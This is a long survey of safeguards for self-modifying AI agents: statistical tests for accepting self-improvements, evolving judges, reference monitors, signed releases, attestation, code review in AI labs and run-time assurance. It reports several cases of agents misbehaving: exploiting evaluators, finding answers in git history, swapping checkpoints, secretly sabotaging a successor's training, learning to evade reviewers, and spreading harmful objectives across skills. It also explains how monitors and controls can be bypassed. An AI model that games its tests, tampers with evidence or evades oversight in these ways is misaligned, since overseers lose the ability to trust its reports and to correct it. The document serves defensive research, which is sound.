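In 144 test cases of monitoring during a run, BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 and was right on 121 of those, or 96%. Counting the 18 cases without a verdict as failures lowers this to 84%. Of 60 deliberate exploits, it identified 50, gave no verdict on eight and wrongly classified two as opportunities to cheat that the agent hadn't used. It also flagged three honest runs as cheating. A language model given the agent's transcript but not the evaluator's records was right only 36% of the time.

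Even without this monitoring, running the evaluator in a separate environment closed the routes in 82% to 95% of the tasks that broke one of the first four rules. None of the six isolation methods tested helped with the rule about crashes and missing results or the rule about meaning.

These experiments audited agents doing ordinary tasks, with a fixed program connecting the agent to the harness. BenchShield reconstructs the agent's commands from the tool calls this program reports. A self-modifying agent might be able to rewrite the program, and would then control part of the evidence, much as the DGM did. The trusted base would therefore have to include the connecting program as well as the evaluator.

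### A hundred worthless changes

A protected test can still accept bad changes by luck. Suppose the repair company's updater proposes 100 worthless changes, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or about 99.4%. On average, five will pass. The common rule of keeping any change that raises the score is usually worse, because a worthless change can have a much higher chance than 5% of raising a noisy score.

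A lifetime error budget, like the one Wu and colleagues use, prevents this. For the *t*-th test, let the chance of a false acceptance be at most

αₜ = 6α/(π²t²)

The budget holds even if the tests aren't independent. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the allowances add up to

(6α/π²) × (π²/6) = α

The system can therefore run indefinitely with a total risk of α.

A simple paired test shows what this costs. The company looks only at bugs that one version fixes and the other doesn't. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these with a probability of at most one half, so it wins all of *m* with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵐ. With α = 5%, the requirements are:

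| Test number | Allowance | Extra bugs a candidate must fix, if it breaks none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 6 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 12 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000030% | 25 |

If the company instead halved the allowance each time, the hundredth candidate would have to fix 105 extra bugs. The slower schedule suits a system meant to run for years.

### Budgets, bets and reused tests

Wu and colleagues used this schedule in the original version of their Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), and later treated it as one option among several. SGM's main addition is a procedure for keeping an honest account of the allowance. The company freezes the candidate, reserves an allowance for it, and only then reveals the confirmation results. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their allowances. A restart must not reset the test number, because an updater that could trigger restarts would then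 get the large first allowance every time. The record of used allowances therefore needs as much protection as the tests.

In one numerical exercise with 2,000 runs, a quick screening test accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5% of runs. SGM accepted no such changes but needed about nine times as many evaluations. Confirming each change at a plain 5% level also accepted none and needed slightly fewer evaluations than SGM, so this exercise is stronger evidence for careful confirmation than for a lifetime budget.

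*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) aims to reduce testing by letting the company stop as soon as the evidence for a candidate is strong enough. The method starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of what it has on the candidate at every task where the candidate and the current version get different results. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate once it has 20 units, and eight wins in a row from the start are enough to get there. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often someone checks the running total.

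In trials where small language models edited their own prompts and no real improvement was available, keeping every change that raised the score led to 13 to 21 accepted changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these were false. PACE accepted almost none. But its guarantee covers each candidate separately, so 100 worthless candidates could still produce five false acceptances on average. SGM can use the same kind of bet with a target that rises as the remaining error allowance shrinks.

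Neither guarantee fully covers an updater that learns from the tests it has to pass. If it sees the results on the same 200 bugs every night, its later proposals will suit those bugs in particular. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, deal with this through a method called REUSE. It tells the updater only which candidate it accepted, if any. The updater can then learn about the tests only from the history of decisions, and it is possible to count those histories. With K candidates per round and *p* acceptances in the first *t* − 1 rounds, there are

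C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ

possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which rounds ended in an acceptance. REUSE divides its error budget among all of them.

The experiment used a small language model to adjust a program that predicts forest types from map data. It ran for 200 rounds and was repeated 30 times, reusing the same 2,000 test examples within each run. An accepted change counted as a false acceptance if it brought no improvement on separate data.

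| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in all runs | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| A 5% test for each candidate, modelled on PACE | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| Error budget divided equally among all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points |

REUSE did well here partly because it had 2,000 examples, while the repair company has only 200 bugs. With one candidate a night, the first candidate would have to fix about eight bugs that the current agent misses, again assuming it breaks none. By the hundredth night, after five acceptances, there are about 71.5 million possible histories, and a candidate would have to fix about 50 bugs that the current agent misses. If the agent already fixes 160 of the 200, only 40 are left and no candidate can pass. The company would need more test bugs, or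 new ones from time to time.

### When an attacker writes the tests

All these methods measure whether the new version is better at the kind of task in the test set. An attacker who writes the test set therefore decides which changes count as improvements.

On Roesner and Kohno's poisoned benchmark, an agent that has learned to skip the certificate check will beat its predecessor on task after task, and PACE would accept it after eight. The agent really is better at the attacker's tasks, so this wouldn't be a statistical error, and more tests would only strengthen the evidence for accepting it. REUSE's secrecy doesn't help either, since the updater can learn the shortcut from poisoned development tasks before the final test begins. Sun and colleagues assume that the test set is an independent sample of the tasks that matter. SGM's guarantee also fails if the confirmation data are contaminated.

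Even an accurate test of bug-fixing doesn't measure whether passwords leak, so the company needs separate security tests that a high score elsewhere can't outweigh. Sun and colleagues have not extended REUSE to safety measures, which they leave for future work.

### When the system outgrows its tests

A test that never changes eventually stops measuring progress. If an agent fixes 198 of 200 bugs, a better agent can fix only two more. Some tasks, such as writing research papers, have no automatic test.

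Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let the judges improve along with the agents:

1. For a fixed period, one frozen judge scores every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival judges and tests them against an "anchor", a fixed set of cases with known correct verdicts.
3. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the judge only if it does better on the anchor.
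4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old judge and scores agents again as needed.

The last step matters because judges can differ widely. In these experiments, one AI reviewer accepted 1% of a set of AI-written papers and another accepted 64% of the same papers. A writing agent could therefore appear to improve greatly just because its judge had changed. Pu and colleagues warn of the same problem in systems that revise their own criteria.

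The method also found a better coding agent, which evolved with its reviewer and solved 82.1% of held-out tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0% for an agent that evolved under fixed tests. Letting judges evolve can also correct a bias. A reviewer from the comparison system accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that earlier judges had accepted and rewarded new judges for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, though it lost some accuracy on the labelled papers.

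This design still depends on a fixed test, the anchor, and anyone who can poison it can influence the choice of every later judge. Agents and judges also share code. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that both the coder and the reviewer used. Sharing code makes the search efficient, but one poisoned change could damage both the agent and its next reviewer. Freezing the current reviewer delays the damage until the next replacement.

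Before the repair company retires its old suite of 200 bugs, it can also run both the old and new suites on several saved versions of the agent. If a later version scores higher than an earlier one on the new suite but lower on the old suite, the company should find out why before it retires the old suite. The comparison won't reveal a fault that both suites miss.

A separate reporting test would let the company measure how much progress is real. Iacob and colleagues divide their data into three parts. The system may learn from the first, select agents and judges with the second, and use the third only after the search is over. Chen and colleagues add that the reporting test needs a grader that doesn't share the errors of the judge used during development. New questions don't help much if the same biased model marks the answers. The reporting test loses its independence once the company uses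 its results to choose between versions.

Unlike performance tests, security tests remain useful after an agent gets a perfect score. A test for leaked passwords, for example, is still needed because the company wants every version to pass it perfectly. But a more capable agent may find a way around such a test, just as Sonnet 4.5 found the answers in git history. The company should therefore keep its old security tests and add new ones as people discover new attacks, and the updater should not be able to remove any of them.

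## Deciding who may approve and install a change

A rule that the updater may never delete a security test must be enforced outside the agent's prompt, because the updater can edit the prompt. Computer security researchers have worked on how to enforce such rules since the 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one machine without trusting each other's programs.

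### The reference monitor

In a 1972 report for the Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and everything they might read or change, and allows or refuses each attempt. It has to meet three conditions:

- It checks every attempt, and programs have no way around it.
- Programs can't alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

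*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) applies these ideas to AI agents, along with the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its job requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the language model as untrusted, so the security argument should still hold if somebody tricks or replaces the model. The monitor may consist of several checkpoints, such as one gateway for tools and another for outgoing network traffic, as long as together they cover every relevant action.

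Self-modification makes all three conditions harder to meet. A monitor guarding a list of known folders would have missed the persistent memory that the hyperagents built for themselves. A safer monitor blocks every lasting write that bypasses the installer, so any storage the agent invents disappears when the job ends. SICA's overseer fails the second condition because the agent can edit it.

The third condition rules out using language models as judges in the monitor, since nobody can analyse their weights completely. A small monitor can check only simple facts, such as whether a signature is valid or a file is going into a permitted folder. Deciding whether a change is a good idea takes judgement, so tests and reviewers have to do that beforehand, and the monitor then checks that their decision has been recorded.

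Few agents have anything like this. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that a modern coding agent already does the work of an operating system, because it divides the machine's resources among several activities, controls how skills reach the outside world and keeps state between sessions. Operating systems gained their protections one at a time, each in response to a particular threat, but agents do this work without those protections.

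### Separation of duties

A reference monitor enforces a policy but doesn't supply one. David Clark and David Wilson proposed a policy for integrity in 1987, based on how businesses prevent fraud. Employees may change the accounts only through approved programs, and the clerk who orders goods can't also approve the payment. The repair company could apply the model like this:

| Clark–Wilson term | At the repair company |
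|---|---|
| Constrained data, which only approved programs may change | Installed skills, harness code, permissions, the log |
| Unconstrained data, which anyone may supply | Bug reports and the updater's drafts |
| Transformation procedure, an approved program that changes constrained data | The installer |
| Integrity verification procedure | A nightly comparison of the installed files with the approved list |
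| Permitted combination of user, program and data | Release manager, installer, skills folder |

The model also forbids anyone who certifies a program from running it. An updater that rewrites the installer, approves the new version and then uses it would break this rule. Gong and colleagues ask for the same separation in self-improving AI. In their view, a change to an evaluator or updater needs approval from an authority that the change can't modify or replace.

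The Clark–Wilson model assumes that programs change rarely enough for people to certify each one by hand. This is true of accounting programs, but the repair agent may edit its own scripts every night, and every edited script would need a new certificate. The company can avoid most of this work by letting only the installer write to protected folders and preventing the agent from changing the installer. People then need to certify only the installer, which handles the agent's scripts as data.

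The installer handles a skill as data, but an agent later runs it as a program. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a coding agent that installs a package can therefore do anything the package can do, so the identity and permissions that somebody approved no longer describe the running agent.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) proposes the rule that "creating capabilities must not confer authority". Under this rule, if the repair agent writes a skill for uploading files, it still needs permission to upload them. The company can enforce this by attaching permissions to the fingerprint of an exact version of the agent instead of to the agent's name. A changed agent then has no permissions until somebody grants them again, preferably for a limited time.

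A new rule can also be put on trial before it becomes permanent. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes new rules for its own behaviour, and a gate outside the agent lets each rule take effect only during testing. The rule becomes permanent if it fixes the failure that prompted it without making a set of protected cases worse by more than a fixed margin. The gate also retests all the active rules together, because a rule that helps in one place can do damage elsewhere.

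### What signatures prove

The installer needs to verify that an approval made on another machine is genuine. The approver can sign the approval digitally with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature covers the file's fingerprint, so changing a single bit of the file makes the check fail.

Code signing proves that somebody with the private key approved exactly these bytes, but not that they are the latest version. An attacker can therefore offer an old release that has a valid signature and a known security hole.

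The Update Framework (TUF), which Justin Samuel and colleagues introduced in 2010, deals with this by dividing the signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | Fingerprints of the files that machines may install | Installation of unapproved files |
| Snapshot | The current version of each targets list | Mixing parts of different releases |
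| Timestamp | The current snapshot, with an expiry date a day or so away | Passing off an old release as current |

Each machine also stores the version numbers it has received and rejects lower ones. The timestamp key signs so often that it has to stay on a connected server, which makes it the easiest key to steal. A thief who has only this key can hide new releases but can't get a new file installed.

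A role can also require several signatures. Suppose five people hold root keys and any three of them must sign. If each key has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least three is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

or about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single key. The company can also lose two keys and still sign. This calculation is too optimistic if all five people keep their keys on the same model of laptop, because one flaw could then expose them all.

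### Where a file came from

TUF protects a finished file but doesn't record how it was made. A system called in-toto, which Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, covers the steps before release. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Each step then produces a signed record with the fingerprints of its input and output files. If somebody swaps a file between testing and packaging, the output of one step no longer matches the input of the next.

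SLSA, which Google proposed in 2021, is a set of security levels for how far a build record can be trusted. At the lowest build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service also keeps its signing key out of the build script's reach, so an agent that controls the script still can't forge the record.

Such substitutions happen with AI agents too. Pu and colleagues note that researchers found unauthorised swaps of checkpoints (saved sets of weights) in PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train models. A chain of fingerprints from the training run to the submitted file would reveal a swap.

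### Checking the machine that checks

An attacker who replaces the installer can skip all these checks. Secure boot makes this harder. The machine's first program is built into the hardware and contains a public key, which it uses to verify the next program before starting it. Each program then verifies the one after it, up to the operating system.

Measured boot blocks nothing but keeps a record. Before the machine starts a component *c*, it updates a register R in a security chip:

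R ← H(R, H(c))

where H is the fingerprint function. Software can add to R but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that starts late can't erase the traces of how it got there.

In remote attestation, another machine sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with R, its record of what software started, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier answer. The other machine can then verify what software started, but not whether an attacker has taken over that software since.

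This works well for a server that runs the same software for months, but a self-modifying agent loads new skills all the time. The loader could measure each one, but R depends on the order they load in. Twenty skills can load in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which is too many to list an acceptable value of R for each. The usual solution is to send a log of the measurements along with R. The checking machine recalculates R from the log to confirm that the log is complete, then looks up each entry in the signed release list.

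### One change, from proposal to installation

On 14 May the repair company's updater writes a new skill for retrying failed downloads. With all this machinery in place, the skill goes through seven steps:

| Step | What happens | Key or record checked |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The updater submits the skill with a list of everything it read while writing it | The updater's key, which is valid only for proposals |
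| Test | A separate machine runs the performance and security tests | The test machine's signed result, with the fingerprints of the skill and the tests |
| Review | An engineer reads the skill and the results | The engineer's own key, on a hardware token |
| Build | A build service packages the agent with the new skill | The three earlier records, compared with the in-toto layout |
| Release | Two of three release managers approve the package | Their targets keys, followed by the snapshot and timestamp keys |
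| Install | The installer fetches the package between jobs | The TUF signatures, version number, expiry date and fingerprint, and the build record |
| Start | The agent restarts and asks for access to customers' code | The security chip's signed measurements, compared with the release list |

A poisoned updater can complete only the first step by itself. If someone changes the skill after the review, its fingerprint no longer matches the engineer's record and the build stops. If someone edits the installed file, the new fingerprint isn't on the release list, and the agent can't access customers' code after its next restart.

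TUF's version rule complicates recovery. When the company finds a poisoned skill and wants to return to its April backup, every machine will reject the backup's lower version number. The release managers have to republish the April files under a new, higher number. An attacker without their keys can't do this, and so can't force the machines back to an old version.

People have to act at two of the seven steps, which is a lot of work if the agent changes every night. The company could approve a class of minor changes in advance, as regulators do for some products. It would then have to define the class strictly, because an attacker who can make a harmful change fit the definition avoids the reviewer.

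### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the new skill turns off the certificate check after two failed attempts. It passes testing because the test servers all have valid certificates, and the engineer skims it and signs. The company then installs a vulnerable skill even though every key and record in the table is in order.

A signature shows who approved which version, but it is no evidence that the version is safe. The SolarWinds attackers altered the company's software before the company signed it, so customers received malicious updates with valid signatures. In SICA's run with Sonnet 4.5, signatures would have accurately recorded that the review committee approved the bad instruction.

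The company can at least use the in-toto layout to require better evidence before anyone signs, such as a record of a particular security test or, if the change is ordinary software, a machine-checked proof. After a mistake, the company can also use these records to identify the machines that have the bad skill and the person who approved it.

Reviewers who approve skills one at a time may also miss some attacks. Pu and colleagues cite one called SkillCascade, which spreads a harmful objective over several skills that are installed together, so each may look harmless on its own. The snapshot role helps a little because it fixes which lists of files belong together, so the company can test that exact combination before release.

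### Keeping approval out of the system's reach

Pu and colleagues recommend keeping three powers outside anything the system can modify: final approval of changes, the root permissions from which all others derive, and the authority to carry out recovery. A candidate version may propose a new safeguard but shouldn't be its only approver. The repair company should therefore keep the release and root keys, the permission server and the backups on machines where the agent has no account.

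They acknowledge that they infer the need for a protected core from the tampering researchers have observed, and that its effectiveness still needs testing. To test it convincingly, researchers would need to attack the same self-modifying system with and without the core, let the system run through many updates, and recheck the core's boundary each time the system changed.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a working research agent built this way. It has an editable "genome" and a "kernel" that the agent can't write to. The genome contains the prompts, tools, skills and notes, and even the procedure for proposing changes. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel.

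The kernel rejects a proposed change if it touches more than 12 files, reaches outside the genome, or changes even one byte of a kernel file. It then compares the new version's performance and cost with the current version's. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the change waits for a person to look at it, because a jump that large is suspicious.

The evidence from this system is limited, though. Its gate evaluated only one change that the agent had derived from its own experience, and rejected it because it cost 2.02 times as much to run as the current version, above the limit of 1.5 times. All the research results came from the original genome. The project therefore shows that such a division is practical, but not that it would keep out a determined attacker. Ganesan saw no attempts to escape the sandbox but didn't search the records for them systematically.

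### When the fixed core needs changing

One objection is that no core can stay fixed forever. A bug in Ganesan's kernel prevented anything from the first 16 runs from reaching the agent's memory until the operator repaired the kernel by hand. In a later experiment, three automatic checks replaced human approval of new research tasks. All three missed a task with reversed scoring, so a record-breaking solution would have ranked below the existing record. If nobody could change the kernel, such mistakes would be permanent.

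But the core only has to be fixed from the system's point of view. People can still change it through a procedure that the system has no part in, and TUF already has one for its most sensitive component, the list of root keys:

1. The keyholders write a new list, with a version number one higher than the old one.
2. Enough holders of the old keys sign it, which proves that the people in charge authorised the change.
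3. Enough holders of the new keys sign it, which proves that they really have those keys.
4. Each machine checks both sets of signatures and from then on trusts only the new list.

A machine that has been switched off for a year must go through every version of the keyholder list it missed, in order, because only the keyholders on one list can approve the next. The updater never signs anything. It may draft an improvement to the installer, but the draft cannot take effect until the keyholders approve it.

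Replacing a root key can be slow even when nothing has gone wrong. The organisation that manages the internet's domain name system first replaced its root signing key in October 2018, a year later than planned, because many servers seemed unprepared.

Key rotation answers only part of the objection. A new installer, unlike a new key, may behave differently from the old one, and the signatures prove only that the keyholders approved it. Pu and colleagues therefore call for new tests whenever the core changes. For example, after a change to the logging code, someone has to check again what the logs capture.

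Rotation also fails if attackers steal enough of the old root keys, since they can then produce a valid list that contains only their own keys. The company would have to visit its machines and reinstall their software from a trusted copy. This is a good reason to keep the authority for recovery separate from the keys for routine approval.

### Laboratories where models write most of the code

The same questions arise on a much larger scale inside AI companies. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's merged code, and a model that does this may work on the training code, tests and security tools that shape its successor.

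Commit rights determine who can add code to the shared codebase. Under the Clark–Wilson rules, a model could propose any change but not merge it. This separation fails if an agent works under an engineer's account. The engineer then appears in the log as the author, and if the same account can also approve changes, nobody can tell whether a second party was involved. Each agent therefore needs its own account without the right to approve changes.

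A shortage of reviewers is harder to fix. If a laboratory merges 100,000 lines of code a day, and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour for five hours a day, the laboratory needs about 67 full-time reviewers. If its models double their output, it needs about 133. Laboratories may be tempted to let models do the reviewing instead.

A second copy of the same model doesn't provide separation of duties, because a backdoor in the weights would affect both copies. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that extra judges add little when they tend to make the same mistakes. They also cite a study in which research agents instructed to evade review learned from the reviewers' detailed feedback, without retraining. A laboratory may therefore want to tell a suspect agent less about why its change was rejected.

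People can concentrate on the changes that matter most. If 1% of those 100,000 lines affect permissions, approvals or the installer, one reviewer can read them all. But this works only if permissions prevent the other 99% from reaching the core, and some changes are dangerous even if they never reach it. For example, code that selects training data can alter the next model without changing any permissions. Pu and colleagues describe tests, called RSI Control Arena, in which agents secretly sabotaged the training of a successor while still doing well at their assigned task. Monitors caught more of the sabotage when they could read the agents' reasoning, but still missed some attacks.

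An employee who can both merge code and sign releases can release a malicious change without breaking into any system. Requiring signatures from two people forces an insider to recruit or deceive a colleague. The rule should also cover accounts used by models, since an agent with valid credentials can do anything those credentials allow, at any hour.

The weights need protection against tampering and theft. A signed fingerprint reveals tampering, because swapping the file changes the fingerprint. It does not prevent theft, and a thief can run the model without the laboratory's controls and look for its weaknesses for as long as they like.

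In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to attack a laboratory's weights and defined five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Their advice includes keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people must authorise access to its weights, and that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The limit is effective because weights are large. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte takes about 116 days, which gives the company time to notice.

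### When the cryptography weakens

All the signature checks work only if nobody can forge a signature. An attacker who could forge the release managers' signatures wouldn't have to steal their keys or get a bad change past a reviewer.

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The statement doesn't name the algorithms, so a company can't tell from it whether its own signatures are affected. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years, but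 now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the operators of national security systems to speed up the same move. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency told them to list where they use public-key algorithms and to deal with equipment they can't patch. In its advisory, the agency stressed that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as the algorithm's strength.

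For the repair company, replacing a signature algorithm is another root-key rotation, but it has a deadline. The old keys must authorise the new ones before attackers can forge the old signatures, because after that a false rotation looks the same as a real one. Secure boot is the most awkward case, because some machines have the public key permanently built into the hardware, and the company may have to replace those machines.

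Once the old signature algorithm fails, a forger could also add a backdated approval to the provenance log, and its signature would look valid. The company can prevent this by signing the entire existing log with a new algorithm before the old one fails, because any entry forged later will be missing from the signed copy.

The newer algorithms may also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, but affects no system in production. Otto also reports that separate work by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of the US post-quantum standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA, without producing a practical attack.

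A cautious company could require two signatures on every release, made with algorithms based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. This makes the installer larger, and its developers have to implement both algorithms correctly.

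## Methods for certifying systems that change after approval

Signed releases suit a company that can approve every new version. Aircraft engineers, robotics researchers and medical regulators have had to approve machines that keep changing afterwards, without anyone reviewing each version. Their methods show what a certifier needs to know before approval, although they weren't designed for self-editing updaters.

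### A simple controller in reserve

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which lets a machine use a controller that nobody has verified. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over early enough. A decision module watches the machine and switches controllers in time. Engineers certify the decision module and the simple controller before use, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), but the complex controller needs no certificate.

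The general name for this approach is run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its simple controller is a single fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. The complex controller can accelerate by at most *a*, the simple controller brakes at rate *b*, and the decision module checks the situation every *T* seconds. It can leave the complex controller in charge until the next check only if the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies

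d > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle covers before the next check if the complex controller does the worst it can. The last term is the braking distance from the speed it has then reached. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *T* = 0.1 s, the condition is

d > 2.0 + 0.01 + 40.8 ≈ 42.8 metres

At any shorter distance, the simple controller has to take over.

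The formula does not depend on how the complex controller works, so the controller could rewrite itself, including its updater, between any two checks and the vehicle would still stop in time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) mentions that safe online updates were one of the original purposes of the design.

However, the formula does depend on properties of the machine, and those can change too. If a new version of the complex controller uses so much computing time that the decision module runs only twice a second, the safe distance grows to about 54 metres. If the brakes wear until *b* is 4 m/s², the safe distance grows to 53 metres, and a vehicle that still switches at 42.8 metres can hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) accordingly describes Simplex as limiting the learning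 controller's authority, so that the controller can act only while the safety argument's assumptions hold.

Two later designs come closer to what a self-modifying system needs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof about the backup controller with checks while the machine runs, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

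In the classic Simplex design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once the system switches to it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead retrains the complex controller after it makes a mistake, then returns control to it. The researchers tested this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. The method isn't recursive, because the designers set the retraining procedure and the system doesn't change it.

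If the assumptions hold, an attacker who controls the complex controller can't make the vehicle crash. The attacker can still reduce its availability by repeatedly triggering the switch to the backup controller, so that the vehicle moves slowly.

The company with the repair agent has a more basic problem because nobody can measure how close an agent is to writing vulnerable code. But the company can measure how far a fault could spread. Suppose its engineers usually need three days to notice a fault and can correct at most 100 customers' programs by hand before the delay becomes unacceptable. A new version that repairs 40 customers' programs a day could affect 120 customers in three days, so the company should limit it to 33 a day until that version has a longer record. The last approved version would act as the simple controller. This doesn't work for leaked passwords, which no later action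 can make secret again, so the company has to block them before they leave.

### NASA's learning flight controllers

Starting in the late 1990s, NASA tested neural networks on a modified F-15 in its Intelligent Flight Control System project. The later version learned during flight so the aircraft could adapt to damage. Engineers normally certify flight software by testing the exact version that will fly, but this network's weights kept changing in the air.

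Part of the solution was a learning rule that limits what the network can learn. In simplified form, it is

dW/dt = −G(eB + L|e|W)

where W is the list of weights, B is the list of signals they multiply, *e* is the error the network is trying to correct, and G and L are positive constants. The second term pulls the weights back towards zero. To see how far they can grow, multiply both sides by W:

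½ d|W|²/dt ≤ G|e||W| × (|B| − L|W|)

If |W| is larger than |B|/L, the right side is negative or zero, so the weights can't grow further. With |B| at most 10 and L = 0.5, weights that start below 20 stay below 20 for the whole flight, whatever happens to the aircraft.

That guarantee covers every state the network could learn, so nobody has to predict which one it will reach, but it holds only while the learning rule stays the same. An updater that set L to zero would remove the limit. Improving the fit might lead to this change, because the second term also keeps the network from fitting its errors exactly.

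An aircraft can fly badly even when its neural network's weights stay within bounds. Pramod Gupta and Johann Schumann at NASA therefore built a tool that estimates the uncertainty of the network's output while it is running. In 2007 John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported flight tests in which the software simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail. With learning switched on, the aircraft's pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft also tended to oscillate in roll, with the pilot's corrections making the motion worse. The mathematical analysis of the weights didn't predict this because it doesn't include the pilot.

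NASA's Stephen Jacklin wrote in 2008 that controllers that truly learn had not reached commercial aircraft because nobody had decided how to certify them. So this work offers methods more than a precedent for approval.

### Software that defends itself

In 2003, Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM described software engineers' version of the self-modification cycle. A program monitors a system, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. Self-protecting software uses this loop to detect and respond to attacks while the system runs.

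In 2014 Bradley Schmerl and colleagues applied it to a model of a news website under a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods the site with traffic. The site could add servers, slow down or block suspicious visitors, or make visitors prove they were human. The planner compared the options because blocking visitors takes few resources but shuts out some real readers.

A system that can only switch a fixed set of defences on or off is much easier to analyse than an agent that writes its own code. With ten defences, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations and 10,240 ways to change one setting, and a computer can check all of them before deployment. A computer can't check every possible change to a skill library, because the updater can add any text.

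The loop also gives attackers something new to aim at:

| Part of the loop | How an attacker can use it |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Send traffic that seems to come from a real customer |
| Analyse | Shift the idea of normal traffic a little at a time |
| Plan | Provoke a response that does more damage than the attack |
| Execute | Steal the permissions that the loop uses to make changes |
| Knowledge | Alter the stored rules that all later decisions depend on |

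In 2017, Anat Bremler-Barr and colleagues described the Yo-Yo attack, which targets planning. The attacker sends a burst of traffic, waits for the site to rent more servers, stops until the site has released them and then starts again. Every part of the site's scaling loop works as designed during the attack. If a ten-minute burst makes the site rent extra servers for an hour, the victim pays for six times as long as the attacker is active.

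Engineers usually keep the loop that manages a system separate from the system itself, so they can protect the loop with stricter permissions. An updater that edits itself is part of both, so this separation works only if part of the loop is protected from changes by the updater.

### Approving medical software before it changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed legal procedure for approving changes in advance. Ordinarily, a company that significantly changes a medical device has to apply again. Under a 2022 law, the company can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without applying again.

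A plan has three parts, as FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) explains:

- A description of each planned change, including whether people or the software itself will install it, and whether every device gets the same change.
- A protocol for making and testing it, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the installation.
- An impact assessment, which covers the risks and benefits of each change, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect.

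The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the company can test. For AI, these might include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting the same type of signal from a new source, or improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. The agency suggests that companies set clear limits on how far automatic updates can go.

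In one example, software highlights possible cancers in medical images taken with an imaging drug. Its plan allows retraining to speed up detection, provided that accuracy doesn't fall below set levels. The company makes image processing 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, and can release the new version without applying again. It then wants to use the software with a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't mention doses and the change could affect safety, so the company has to submit a new application.

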